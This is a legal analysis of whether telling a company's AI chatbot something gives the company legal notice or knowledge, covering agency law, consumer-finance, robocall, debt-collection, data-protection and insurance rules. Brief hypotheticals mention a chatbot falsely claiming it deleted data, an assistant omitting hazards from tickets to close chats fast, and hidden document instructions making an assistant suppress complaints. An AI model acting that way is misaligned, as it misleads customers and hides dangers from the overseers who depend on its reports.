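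People at the company may also know something that the assistant doesn't. DeMott imagines that Isabella knows a painting is forged and lets Bernard, who believes it is a genuine Vermeer, sell it as one. Isabella can be liable for fraud because she used Bernard as an innocent instrument, much as if she had handed the buyer a catalog that she knew was wrong. Likewise, if the retailer's managers know that the plugs melt and let the assistant keep telling customers that the heater is safe, the assistant's ignorance won't protect the retailer. This argument holds even if the assistant is merely a tool.

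### Looking to the programmer's knowledge

When a legal question depends on knowledge and a program did the acting, a court can consider what the programmer knew. Singapore's highest court did this in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using its own software. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side left the exchange with very few orders. B2C2's program fell back on a preset price and sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate. No person on either side approved the trades. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

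Quoine argued that the other traders had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew it. The majority held that because the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer of B2C2's software. They considered his state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades were made. He had not written it expecting to exploit such a mistake, so Quoine lost on this point.

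Under this approach, the retailer would count as knowing very little about the heater. The employees who wrote the assistant's instructions last spring couldn't have known about a plug that melted in November. But if they foresaw that customers would report hazards and told the assistant to issue refunds without asking questions, their state of mind would be relevant, though they would still have known about a kind of event rather than this customer's heater.

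The comparison with *Quoine* is also imperfect because a language model's replies are much harder to predict from its instructions. The trading program did what its programmer had told it to, so it made sense to ask what the programmer knew. The person who writes an assistant's instructions may have no idea how it will respond to a particular complaint.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. A similar test would help the heater customer considerably, because a reasonable person who read the message about the melted plug would recognize a hazard. But this was a dissent about whether to undo some very strange trades, so it is weak support for a general rule that companies know what their software receives.

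### When could an artificial agent know something?

Samir Chopra, a philosopher, and Laurence White, a lawyer, have developed the most detailed proposal for attributing knowledge to companies through software. In *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals* (2005), they ask separately when an artificial agent knows something and when its principal can be said to know it too.

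Chopra's *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information* begins with a stranger asking whether you know the time. You say yes while reaching for your phone. People will call information knowledge if they can easily get at it and use it. Chopra and White therefore say that an artificial agent knows a fact if the fact is true and the agent has ready access to it, can use it to do its job, and acquired it through a reliable process. Amazon's website, for instance, knows a customer's address if the address is correct, the software can look it up without an impractically long search and use it to ship books, and the address didn't end up in the database by accident.

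The heater message does well on this test during the chat and less well afterwards:

| Condition | During the chat | A month later, with the transcript in an archive |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is true | Yes, if the plug really melted | Same |
| The agent has ready access to it | Yes, the message is in the context window | Only if the assistant can search old chats easily |
| The agent can use it in its job | Yes, if the job includes recording faults or raising safety problems | Doubtful if the assistant handles one refund at a time |
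| The agent acquired it reliably | Probably, since the message is short and came through the normal channel | Probably, if the archive is intact |

The third condition depends on what the agent can do with the information, so an assistant that has a tool for opening safety tickets may know about the hazard even if it never uses the tool. It also means the assistant knows less if the retailer gives it a narrower job, which is awkward if the point is to stop companies from arranging their own ignorance.

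The second condition also has an odd consequence. If the retailer bought search software that let any of its AI systems find every past mention of a melted plug in a second, the archive's contents would be much closer to knowledge, although nobody had told the retailer anything new. This fits the everyday idea that information is more "known" when it is at hand, but it fits badly with legal duties that have deadlines, because someone would have to decide on which day the archive became searchable enough.

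The first condition raises a simpler problem, which is that the assistant can't know the plug melted if the customer lied. It can still know that the customer said so, which is enough for a duty triggered by a report of a hazard.

Passing the test establishes only what the program knows. To attribute that knowledge to the retailer, Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations*, would treat artificial agents as legal agents of the companies that use them. What the program knows could then pass to the company in the usual way, within limits such as duties of confidentiality. The Restatement's comment rules out treating programs as legal agents.

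Chopra's main argument for taking the step anyway is against what he calls the "automation screen", the defense that no humans were involved. Google used it to answer worries about scanning Gmail, and the US government had used it to defend the scanning of messages on Harvard's network. Chopra thinks it fails because a program that has the data can process it or pass it on, with or without a human reader. Chopra and White predicted in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* that companies would become more likely to be credited with knowledge of users' information as software got better at handling language. Software has improved enormously since then, but the decisions discussed here have not followed the prediction.

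### Should courts treat the assistant as an agent anyway?

Kolt surveys the scholarship and finds serious arguments both for and against applying agency law to AI systems. John Fischer argued in 1997 that if a business uses a computer the way it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Bayern, who proposed the memberless company, thinks agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected behavior by algorithms. In a 2006 article, DeMott compared AI agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt mentions a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous.

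Kolt uses agency law only as a way to study AI agents and does not examine how it applies to them legally. Human agents have a duty to tell their principals important facts that they know or should know, and Kolt thinks it reasonable to require something similar of AI agents. But Kolt calls working out what an AI agent "knows" an open scientific question. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), by Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, also finds only a partial match between the technical and legal ideas of an agent. People in both fields have thought hard about getting an agent to do what its principal wants, but computer scientists have paid much less attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with. The lack of attention to outsiders is awkward here because imputation exists largely for their benefit.

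The strongest reason to extend imputation is DeMott's point about incentives. If the law imputes what a support worker hears but not what a chatbot receives, a retailer can reduce its legal knowledge by replacing the worker with a chatbot. The retailer also controls the chatbot more closely than it controlled the worker, since it writes the chatbot's instructions and decides whether the chatbot can report a safety problem.

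The number of conversations is a weaker objection to imputation than it seems. If 500 support workers each took 20 calls a day, they would also handle 10,000 conversations, and the retailer would be charged with every fact they heard that was material to their duties, even though its managers couldn't listen to all the calls. Imputation already applies to very large businesses, though scale may be a good reason for some statutes to require actual awareness.

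What a model learned in training is a more serious problem. If US courts mostly disregard where an agent learned a fact, and the assistant counts as an agent, then the retailer might be charged with facts from the model's training data, which could include an old news report about the same plug. An employer who hires an experienced electrician wants the electrician's past knowledge, but a model was trained on a large part of the public internet. A workable rule would have to cover only information that the system received while working for the deployer, which is closer to Loewenstein's statement of the doctrine than to DeMott's.

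Forgetting is a smaller problem. DeMott explains that a principal isn't charged with a fact the agent has forgotten by the time it acts for the principal. The retailer might argue that this limit applies because the assistant loses the complaint about the plug as soon as the conversation ends. But DeMott's examples involve things agents learned before they worked for the principal, when they had no duty to remember them. The assistant received the complaint while doing the retailer's work, and the retailer chose whether to save it.

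The exception for disloyal agents would also apply fairly well to AI systems. Suppose the retailer rewards its AI vendor for closing chats quickly, and the assistant ends up leaving hazards out of its tickets. This resembles Bernard protecting his commission, so the retailer should still be treated as knowing about the hazards. If an outsider hid instructions in a document to make the assistant suppress complaints, the case would look more like the bribe, and the retailer would have a better argument for the exception.

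Agency law could also work against injured customers. Kolt quotes the law professor Simon Chesterman's warning that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency may be least useful when an AI system goes beyond its user's control. A customer would often want the assistant treated as a tool when it says something harmful and as an agent when it receives a warning. These positions can be consistent, because a court can decide separately for each rule whether software should count. But the court would need a reason to treat the rules differently, other than that the customer would win.

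Even if the assistant is treated as a tool, the message may still have reached the retailer. An answering machine is also a tool, and a message left on it has reached its owner's equipment. The rules on notice determine whether delivery alone has legal effect.

In many cases a court could avoid deciding whether software can be an agent, because some human employee will know enough. Suppose a product manager sees from the weekly figures that the assistant receives about five hazard reports a day, and knows that none goes to the safety team. The manager is an ordinary agent and both facts are material to the job, so Section 5.03 imputes them to the retailer. The retailer still wouldn't know which customer's plug had melted, but it would know that customers were reporting dangers and that the safety team wasn't getting the reports.

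## Does telling a company's chatbot something give the company legal notice?

Often it does. A company can receive legal notice through its chatbot even if no employee reads the message, as long as it uses the chatbot to receive messages of that kind. This helps the sender only where the law requires notice. Some similar-looking duties begin only when the company knows something, and an unread message counts for much less under those duties.

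Notice can bind a recipient who is unaware of it because the recipient controls what happens after delivery. Otherwise, a landlord could keep charging rent to a tenant who had given notice to leave by not opening the tenant's letter. One of them has to bear the risk that the letter goes unread, and the landlord can more easily prevent that.

The same reasoning helps the heater customer. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer who has accepted goods and finds a defect must notify the seller within a reasonable time or lose any remedy. This customer told the support assistant, which the retailer uses to take complaints about its goods. The retailer should therefore lose if it argues that the customer never reported the defect, even though no person there knew about the plug. This reasoning applies only to the customer's own claim. Product-safety law determines whether the message also starts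 a duty to tell a regulator.

### Notice without an agent

Under section 5.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a notification given to a human agent counts as notice to the company if the agent has actual or apparent authority to receive it. Actual authority comes from what the company told the agent. The American Law Institute defines apparent authority as arising when an outsider reasonably believes the agent has authority because of something the company did, such as seating the agent at a desk marked "Complaints". The notice binds the company even if the agent throws it away, unless the sender knew or had reason to know that the agent was working against the company.

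Like the rule on imputation, section 5.02 requires an agent, so it probably doesn't cover chatbots. But notice doesn't always need an agent. For example, a letter pushed through the slot in an office door can be good notice.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, applies this idea to electronic messages. Under section 15, a company receives a message when it enters a system that the company has designated or uses for messages of that type, provided the system can process the message and the company can retrieve it. Under both the uniform text and the Massachusetts version, receipt occurs "even if no individual is aware" of it. The Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but conduct can show agreement, and a retailer that offers support by chat has presumably agreed.

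The company only has to use the system, not own it, so the retailer can't avoid receipt on the ground that another company's computers run the model. A retailer that keeps no transcripts could argue that it could never retrieve the message. That argument is slightly better, but it is still weak if the message passed through the retailer's own server, where the retailer could have saved it. One reason the Act's drafters tied receipt to systems the recipient can access was to prevent people from avoiding receipt by leaving messages on a server.

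The parties are more likely to dispute whether the chat is meant for that type of message. A retailer's support chat is clearly a system for receiving complaints about heaters, but it is much less clear that it is a system for receiving a notice that ends the lease on the retailer's warehouse.

Section 15 covers only whether and when a message arrived, and other law determines the message's legal effect. Under that section, an automatic acknowledgment proves that something arrived but does not by itself prove that the content received matched what the sender wrote. A chatbot's reply is often better evidence than a standard acknowledgment because it repeats some of the content, as in "I'm sorry to hear that your plug melted."

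### A disputed bank transfer

Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers, makes it unusually easy for a consumer to give notice. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a consumer gives notice by taking "steps reasonably necessary" to provide the bank with the relevant information, "whether or not a particular employee or agent" receives it. The consumer can do this in person, by telephone or in writing, and a message typed into the bank's own chat window very probably counts as writing.

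The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, publishes official comments on it. According to its *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, reasonable notice limits the customer's losses even if it goes to an address or number other than the one the bank specified. The customer can leave out the account number if the bank can identify the account some other way.

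The following example uses the sums from one of the CFPB's examples and adds a chatbot to show how much money can depend on this. A thief steals a debit card on Monday, and the customer notices the same day. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday morning. That afternoon the customer tells the bank's chatbot about the theft, and it replies with tips on card security. The thief takes another $600 on Thursday, and the customer reaches a bank employee on Friday.

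If Tuesday's chat counts as notice, the customer bears $50 and the bank bears the other $650. If only Friday's call counts, the customer can bear $500, provided the bank shows that timely notice would have prevented Thursday's loss.

The bank also has to investigate after a customer gives notice of an error, generally within 10 business days, or 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the account. It has more control over how customers give notice for this purpose. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* allows it to require a particular phone number or address, but only if it has reasonable procedures for referring customers who contact it another way. A chatbot that reliably gives customers the right number may meet that condition. If the bank doesn't investigate, the customer can sue for actual losses plus $100 to $1,000, and sometimes for triple damages.

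The chatbot has to recognize a dispute before it can refer anyone, and the difference between a dispute and a routine question is sometimes small. According to the same comments, a customer who only asks whether a payment went through has not reported an error, but one who asks for documentation of the payment has reported one, unless they clearly want a duplicate for tax or other records.

### What the CFPB found about chatbots

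The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) warned that a chatbot might recognize a dispute only if the customer used particular words, and might miss that a customer was "invoking their federal rights". One customer complained that a bank's chat service had twice promised to open a dispute that never appeared, but the customer referred to "agents", so it is unclear whether people or software made the promises. All ten of the largest US commercial banks were using chatbots at the time, and an estimated 37% of the population had interacted with a bank's chatbot in 2022.

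This is fairly weak evidence about current systems. The CFPB relied largely on individual complaints and did not measure how often chatbots missed disputes. Many of the chatbots it described followed menus or keyword lists, whereas a current language model would very probably recognize "I never sent this" as a dispute. The more likely failure now is the one in the heater example, where the assistant interprets the message correctly but has no instruction or tool for passing it on.

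The report never had legal force. A note in it says that it imposes no obligations and does not interpret any statute or regulation. The CFPB has since marked the report's companion blog post as archived and possibly outdated, but the report had no such label as of July 2026. Withdrawing the report would change little for banks, because the duties come from Regulation E.

### "Stop calling me"

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires a company to have a person's consent for many automated calls and texts, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets rules on how people can withdraw it. The FCC's earlier rules were good for chatbot users because, according to Manatt's *FCC Delays “Revoke All” Provision of New Revocation Rules*, a consumer could revoke consent by "any reasonable method" and a company could not designate an exclusive method.

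The FCC reversed this with rules that took effect on November 25, 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* that a company may now choose one of three exclusive methods: a spoken or keypress opt-out during the call, a standard word such as "stop" in reply to a text, or an opt-out website or phone number. It must disclose the choice clearly on the call or in the text. A company that hasn't chosen a method must still honor requests made "in any reasonable manner".

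Typing "stop calling me" into a company's support chat probably withdraws consent if the company hasn't designated a way to opt out, but probably has no effect if it has properly designated text replies. If the company sends people to a web page where a chatbot handles opt-outs, the chatbot is the official channel.

It is also unclear which calls an opt-out sent by chat would stop. If someone opts out in response to an informational message, such as a payment reminder, the company can treat the request as covering only that category of message. An opt-out from a marketing call ends all automated marketing from that caller. A request in a support chat may not be a response to any particular call, so a sensible assistant would ask what the customer wants to stop.

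The company currently has ten business days to comply. Gayed (2026), in *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*, notes that the FCC is asking whether to shorten this period, with reply comments due on December 28. Under the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, trial courts in private lawsuits don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the statute, so a court could disagree with the FCC about exclusive methods.

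If the opt-out was valid and nobody acted on it, the customer can claim $500 for each unlawful call. A court can raise this to $1,500 if the company acted "willfully or knowingly". Five more calls would cost the company $2,500, or up to $7,500. An unread chat message could make the calls unlawful without showing that the company knew they were.

### "I have a lawyer"

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which mainly covers companies that collect debts for others, has a different trigger. A collector generally can't contact a consumer directly about a debt if it "knows" that a lawyer represents the consumer on that debt and knows, or can readily find out, the lawyer's name and address.

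Courts have read "knows" fairly strictly. In *Schmitt v. FMA Alliance* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a creditor's knowledge that a debtor had a lawyer did not automatically count as the collector's knowledge. Telling the original lender's chatbot about the lawyer therefore probably doesn't help a consumer against the collector. Telling the collector's own chatbot is better, but if no employee reads the message, the collector can argue that nobody at the company knew.

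The consumer would do better to add "stop contacting me". Under the same statute, a collector must stop most communication once a consumer "notifies" it in writing. The CFPB's comments on its debt collection rule apply this to electronic messages sent through a medium the collector accepts, and treat the notification as complete on receipt. So the request to stop takes effect when it arrives, while the statement about the lawyer in the same message may not take effect until somebody reads it.

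If the collector knew and kept calling, the consumer can recover actual losses, legal fees and up to $1,000 in additional damages. The collector has a defense for genuine errors, but only if it maintained procedures reasonably designed to prevent them. A collector will struggle to show that it had such procedures if consumers tell its chatbot every day that they have lawyers and the chatbot passes none of this on.

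### A harassment complaint to an HR assistant

US federal employment law makes an employer liable for harassment by a coworker if the employer "knew or should have known" about it and failed to take prompt corrective action. A complaint to a human-resources chatbot is strong evidence that the employer should have known, because employers are expected to have a working way of receiving complaints. In *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), the Supreme Court listed failing to respond to complaints and failing to provide a system for making them among the evidence that can show an employer was negligent.

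Whether telling the assistant something gives the company notice depends on the assistant's job. A federal appeals court held in *Huston v. Procter & Gamble* (2009) that an employer knows what an employee learns about harassment if that employee is senior enough or is employed specifically to deal with harassment. An assistant that the employer advertises for reporting misconduct resembles an employee hired to deal with harassment. One that answers questions about dental insurance doesn't, although workers may not see the difference if both appear as "Ask HR".

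When the harasser is a supervisor, the chat can matter even if nobody's knowledge is at issue. If the supervisor didn't fire, demote or similarly punish the victim, the employer can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care and that the victim unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. A worker who complained to the official assistant used the procedure. An employer that ignored the complaint may lose the defense. It could then owe back pay as well as compensatory and punitive damages, which are capped at $50,000 to $300,000 depending on the employer's size.

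### Requests about personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company for a copy of their personal data or, in many cases, ask it to delete the data. The company normally has one month to respond. The request doesn't have to take a particular form, so "send me everything you have on me" can be enough.

Regulators differ somewhat on which channels people can use to make requests. Under guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which applies nearly identical law, people can make requests to any part of an organization, orally or in writing, which easily covers a support chatbot. The European Data Protection Board lets a company that offers a suitable channel disregard requests sent through one "clearly not intended" for them, but this exception probably doesn't cover a general customer service chat. California lets businesses designate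 channels, but a business that receives a request elsewhere must either treat it as valid or explain how to submit it properly.

If nobody acts on the request, the person can complain to a regulator or sue. The maximum EU fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though a single missed request is unlikely to lead to a fine close to that. The chatbot can make things worse by replying "I've deleted your data" when it has no tool for deleting anything, because the company then has a false statement on record as well as an unanswered request.

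### Can the company refuse to accept notice by chatbot?

A company might put a line above the chat window stating that the assistant cannot accept legal notices, complaints or requests. How well this works depends on the duty:

| What the person tells the chatbot | Would the disclaimer work? |
|---|---|
| A thief used my card (limiting the customer's loss) | Very unlikely, since the bank can't confine reasonable notice to one address |
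| A thief used my card (starting an investigation) | Only if the bank reliably refers the customer to the right channel |
| Stop calling me | Not by itself; the company must disclose an exclusive method on its calls or texts |
| I have a lawyer | Not if a person at the collector reads the message |
| A coworker is harassing me | Partly, if the employer has another channel that works and the assistant directs people to it |
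| Send me my data | Probably not in the UK, possibly in the EU, and in California only with directions |

The bank can't solve its problem through its customer agreement either. The CFPB's comments bar any agreement that raises the customer's liability above the regulation's limits. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* adds that the bank can't waive a consumer's rights under the statute.

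Where no special rule applies, a clear disclaimer is more likely to prevent notice. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a recipient designate one system for a certain type of message, and the parties can change its default rule on receipt by agreement. Apparent authority requires a reasonable belief that the chatbot can accept notice, which is hard to justify when the company has posted a disclaimer to the contrary just above the chat.

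Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that boilerplate disclaimers should not defeat apparent authority when a company presents a chatbot as an official service channel. The article is about chatbots' promises, including a case in which a customer reportedly spent an hour talking a small shop's chatbot into an 80% discount. Most people would doubt that a chatbot could grant that. Passing on a complaint is a much more ordinary part of customer service, so the argument is stronger for notice than for discounts. But the rule that a program can't be an agent is still an obstacle.

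The assistant's replies can also undercut the disclaimer. If the disclaimer above the chat window rules out complaints but the assistant replies "I've logged your complaint and our team will be in touch", the customer has good reason to stop looking for another way to complain. A court would probably give the specific reply more weight than the general warning, particularly if the company had allowed such replies for months.

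A company that wants notices to go elsewhere should therefore have the assistant recognize them and tell the customer where to send them. Several of these rules accept or require this, and current models are good at it. But an assistant that can recognize a dispute and give the customer a phone number could usually also open a ticket, so the company may have to explain why it made the customer report the dispute again.

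## When should a company have known what its conversations contained?

When a duty depends on knowledge, delivering a message to a company's chatbot is not enough by itself to trigger the duty. But many rules also cover a company that should have known what the message said, which usually means that a reasonable system would have brought it to the employee who needed it. Such a system would probably bring the message about the melted plug to that employee within days, since the message makes the danger obvious and software can now find such messages at little expense. What a company should have known does not count under a statute that requires actual knowledge, such as the one that set the pension deadline in *Sulyma*.

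### Would reasonable routines have delivered the message?

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the same rule determines when notice and knowledge take effect for an organization. The test is whether reasonable routines would have brought the information to the person handling the transaction. An organization exercises due diligence if it maintains such routines and its people reasonably comply with them, according to the text published by the West Virginia Legislature, which matches the New York State Senate's.

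This can hurt the retailer's own claim against the manufacturer that sold it the heaters. The retailer too must complain within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have discovered it. Suppose the customer mentions the melted plug on November 3, but the purchasing manager who deals with the manufacturer first hears of the problem in May, after a fire. If an ordinary routine, such as a weekly list of product faults, would have reached the manager by November 10, the manufacturer can argue that the reasonable time began then. The retailer could lose its claim because it waited until May to complain.

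The retailer might argue that no employee had the job of reading chats, but that would be a weak defense. The Code does excuse individuals from passing on information unless doing so is part of their regular duties, or they have reason to know of the transaction and that the information would materially affect it. This protects a company whose warehouse worker kept quiet about an overheard complaint, but it is a poor excuse for having no routine at all. A court could easily find a call center's routines unreasonable if its workers had no way to report a dangerous product, and the same should apply to a company whose assistant has no way to report one.

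A retailer with a decent routine has a much better argument, even when the routine fails, because the Code requires only reasonable compliance with it. If the assistant opens a ticket for 95% of hazard reports but missed this one, the retailer may well have exercised due diligence.

The test has a gap when software handles a transaction from start to finish, because no individual is conducting it. A court would probably look to the employee responsible for that kind of transaction, since otherwise a company could avoid ever being treated as knowing the information by automating the job. The test also applies only to particular transactions, so it doesn't determine when the retailer must warn a regulator or its other customers.

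### Information within a company's reach

UK insurance law puts more weight on what a company could have found by searching. The *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business seeking insurance to disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, and a "circumstance" includes any communication the business has received. A company counts as knowing only what its senior managers and the people arranging its insurance know. But it ought to know whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it would have revealed, including information held by others.

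Suppose the retailer operates in the UK and is renewing its liability insurance. None of its managers has heard about melted plugs, but its archive holds 3.65 million conversations from the past year. Nobody could reasonably read them all, but searching them for fires, burns and electric shocks is much less to ask and bears directly on the insurer's risk. If the retailer can access the transcripts, it probably can't avoid the search just because another company stores them.

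The retailer could lose money over this even if it acted honestly. If the insurer charged £10,000 but would have charged £12,500 had it known about the reports, it can reduce any payout to 80% of the full amount. If the retailer's failure to disclose them was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can refuse to pay anything.

Under the Act, the customer also doesn't have to volunteer what the insurer ought to know. The insurer ought to know something if an employee or agent knew it and should have passed it to the underwriter, the person deciding whether to accept the risk. It also ought to know any information it holds that is readily available to the underwriter. According to the explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, Parliament intended underwriters to make a reasonable effort to search sources such as the insurer's electronic records.

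Suppose a bakery tells its insurer's claims chatbot about a small electrical fire in March, then applies for a new policy in June without mentioning it. If a human claims handler had taken the report, the insurer would probably be treated as knowing about the fire. With a chatbot, the bakery has to show that the transcript was readily available to the underwriter. That should be easy if past chats appear in the customer's file, and much harder if they are in a separate system that the underwriter can't open. The insurer therefore has some incentive to keep the systems separate, although under the Act an individual who deliberately avoids confirming a suspicion is treated as knowing the fact.

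German law puts more weight on how a company organizes its information. In a 1996 judgment about contaminated land, the Federal Court of Justice held that organizations must store information that is likely to matter later, make it available to the people who need it, and look it up when there is a reason to. A company that fails to do so can count as knowing what it would have learned if it had. The court's main reason was equality: someone who deals with a company whose information is spread across departments should be no worse off than someone who deals with a single trader, who would have known all of it.

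The equality argument also limits the duty, because a single trader forgets things. The court warned against charging organizations with knowledge far beyond human ability. German scholars have been discussing how modern technology affects this rule since at least 2018, when Gerald Spindler and Andreas Seidel wrote about big data and Philipp Hacker wrote about AI. Fast search weakens one possible reason for the limit but not the other. If the limit exists because searching old files is burdensome, a retailer that can search three years of chats in seconds should have to do it. But the retailer shouldn't have to remember a minor complaint that any shopkeeper would have forgotten if the limit exists to treat customers of large and small businesses equally. Under either reading, the retailer should be treated as knowing about a melted plug reported last week, because a shopkeeper would remember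 it.

### Can a court add together what different employees know?

Sometimes several employees know enough between them, though none does alone. The best-known authority for combining their knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals decision from the First Circuit. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, James McDonough visited the same branch, handed one teller between two and four checks, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports, and a jury convicted it.

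The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their employment. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and another knew a second part, the bank knew both. The bank complained that this instruction encouraged the jury to convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The appeals court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide knowledge among their employees.

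The case is weaker support for combining employees' knowledge than its reputation suggests. The opinion describes two head tellers who knew about both McDonough's withdrawals and the duty to report, although Diamantis presents it as a case where no employee knew both. A former teller testified that one of the two had once decided not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The government also had to prove willfulness, either through a particular employee or by showing that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its obligations.

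Other courts have been wary. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (D.C. Circuit, 2010), a contractor advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material. It had promised to avoid and disclose conflicts of interest, but it also worked for companies with a stake in the subject. After the trial judge told jurors to combine employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information", they found that the contractor had knowingly made false claims for payment. Damages and penalties came to about $6.5 million.

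The appeals court vacated the judgment on those claims because jurors could have found that the company knowingly made a false statement even if no individual knew about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, applies to deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge. The court thought that pooling employees' knowledge went further and effectively punished negligence. In 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice similarly refused to combine different employees' knowledge to show that a company had harmed investors intentionally and immorally.

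However, the D.C. Circuit also held that a plaintiff may be able to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard by showing that a contractor's structure prevented it from learning the truth. This is probably the most useful part of the opinion for chatbots. A retailer has this kind of structure if customers regularly report hazards to its assistant but the assistant has no connection to the safety team.

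Pooling employees' knowledge wouldn't cover a message that no employee read, because even the First Circuit added up only what employees knew. Pooling could still matter for facts about the system. Suppose an analyst knows that five customers a day report hazards, an engineer knows that the assistant can't contact the safety team, and the two have never spoken. In the First Circuit, the retailer might count as knowing both facts. In the D.C. Circuit, at least under the False Claims Act, a plaintiff would have to show that the retailer was reckless or deliberately ignorant.

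Diamantis also points out that having all the facts is different from drawing the conclusion. If two tellers at different branches each know that a customer withdrew $5,500, adding their knowledge together gives the bank two separate facts. Somebody still has to realize that it was the same customer and that the total is $11,000. If courts treated a company as knowing every conclusion that follows from what its employees know, the company would have to be logically omniscient. Getting from the analyst's and engineer's facts to "our safety team is missing hazard reports" takes very little reasoning. Working out that plugs from one supplier fail after 300 hours of use takes much more, even if the sales records and complaints together would prove it.

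### A score for how easily a company could find out

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to make this measurable. The idea is that a company's knowledge depends on how quickly and reliably it can establish a fact using its people and software. Each possible search gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + search time / reference time) × (1 − total error)

The reference time sets how quick a search has to be in a particular context. A search that takes exactly that long has its score halved. Total error covers mistakes in retrieving documents, generating an answer from them and verifying the answer. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that all three steps work is the product of the chances that each one works.

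In this framework, a company has constructive knowledge of a fact if its best available search scores at or above a threshold. For actual knowledge, the company must also have run that search.

Suppose the retailer could find out in six minutes whether any customer has reported a melted plug, with error rates of 10% for retrieval, 2% for generation and 5% for verification. The chance that all the steps work is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.84. The score then depends on the reference time:

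| Reference time | Speed factor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 30 minutes | 0.83 | 0.70 (just under) |
| 1 hour | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 8 hours | 0.99 | 0.83 |

Perrier uses a threshold of 0.7 in a small simulation. At that threshold, the retailer should have known about the plug if the reference time is one hour, but not if it is five minutes. The search, the archive and the customer's message are the same in both cases. At a threshold of 0.85, the retailer would have no constructive knowledge however long the reference time, because the errors alone keep the score below 0.84.

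So what the retailer should have known still depends on a legal judgment, made in choosing the formula's two thresholds. Perrier leaves it to future research to ground those thresholds in regulatory practice.

The simulation compared an old-fashioned keyword search with a modern AI search on 62 invented company documents. On two of the four test questions, the keyword search found everything it needed and made no errors. It scored only about 0.63, below the threshold, because it took around six seconds while the AI search took two. (The scores imply a reference time of roughly ten seconds.) This result is strange, since a judge would be very unlikely to excuse a company's ignorance because a search took four seconds longer.

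The reference time should depend on how soon the company has a duty to act. If it has several days to act on a danger, an overnight search is fast enough. But even with a reference time of 24 hours, a perfectly accurate search that takes 24 hours scores only 0.5, and a company shouldn't escape constructive knowledge just because such a search runs overnight.

One of the measures Perrier suggests, the share of all cases that a classifier gets wrong, can also mislead. Five in 10,000 of the retailer's conversations report a hazard, so a program that labeled every conversation harmless would be right 99.95% of the time but miss every report of a melted plug. For rare dangers, a court would need to know separately how many real reports the system catches and how many of its alerts are false.

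The framework is more useful for organizing evidence than for producing a single number, which would add little and could easily make an arbitrary choice look scientific. A retailer that claims it couldn't have found the message would have to state how long a search takes and how often it fails. The other side could then test those figures, which is better than arguing in general terms about how hard the message was to find.

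### Comparing the company with its peers

Diamantis, in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, describes existing doctrine as either doing far too little or risking far too much. Companies win whenever their knowledge is scattered if a plaintiff must find one employee who knew everything. If courts instead combine what all employees knew, companies may count as knowing things that nobody could realistically have put together.

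Diamantis's alternative depends on effort and obviousness. *Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge*, a short summary of the proposal on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, defines effort as what it would cost this particular company to build a system that puts an employee with enough authority in a position to know the information. Obviousness is the extent to which similar companies already gather and process the same kind of information. Under the proposal, courts should be more willing to treat the company as knowing the information as effort decreases and obviousness increases.

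The aim is to get companies to spend a sensible amount on finding things out. Another dollar of monitoring is worth spending if it prevents more than a dollar of harm, so the right amount differs between a chemical plant and a bookshop. It would also differ among chatbots, since a retailer of electric heaters has much more reason to look for hazard reports than a retailer of greeting cards.

Applied literally, the full version of the proposal might not cover the melted plug, because it starts from what employees know and adds only conclusions that are not too distant from it, and no employee knew about this plug. The shorter summary doesn't contain that restriction. A court could also start from something employees did know, such as the fact that a few hazard reports came in regularly, and ask how hard it would have been to look at them.

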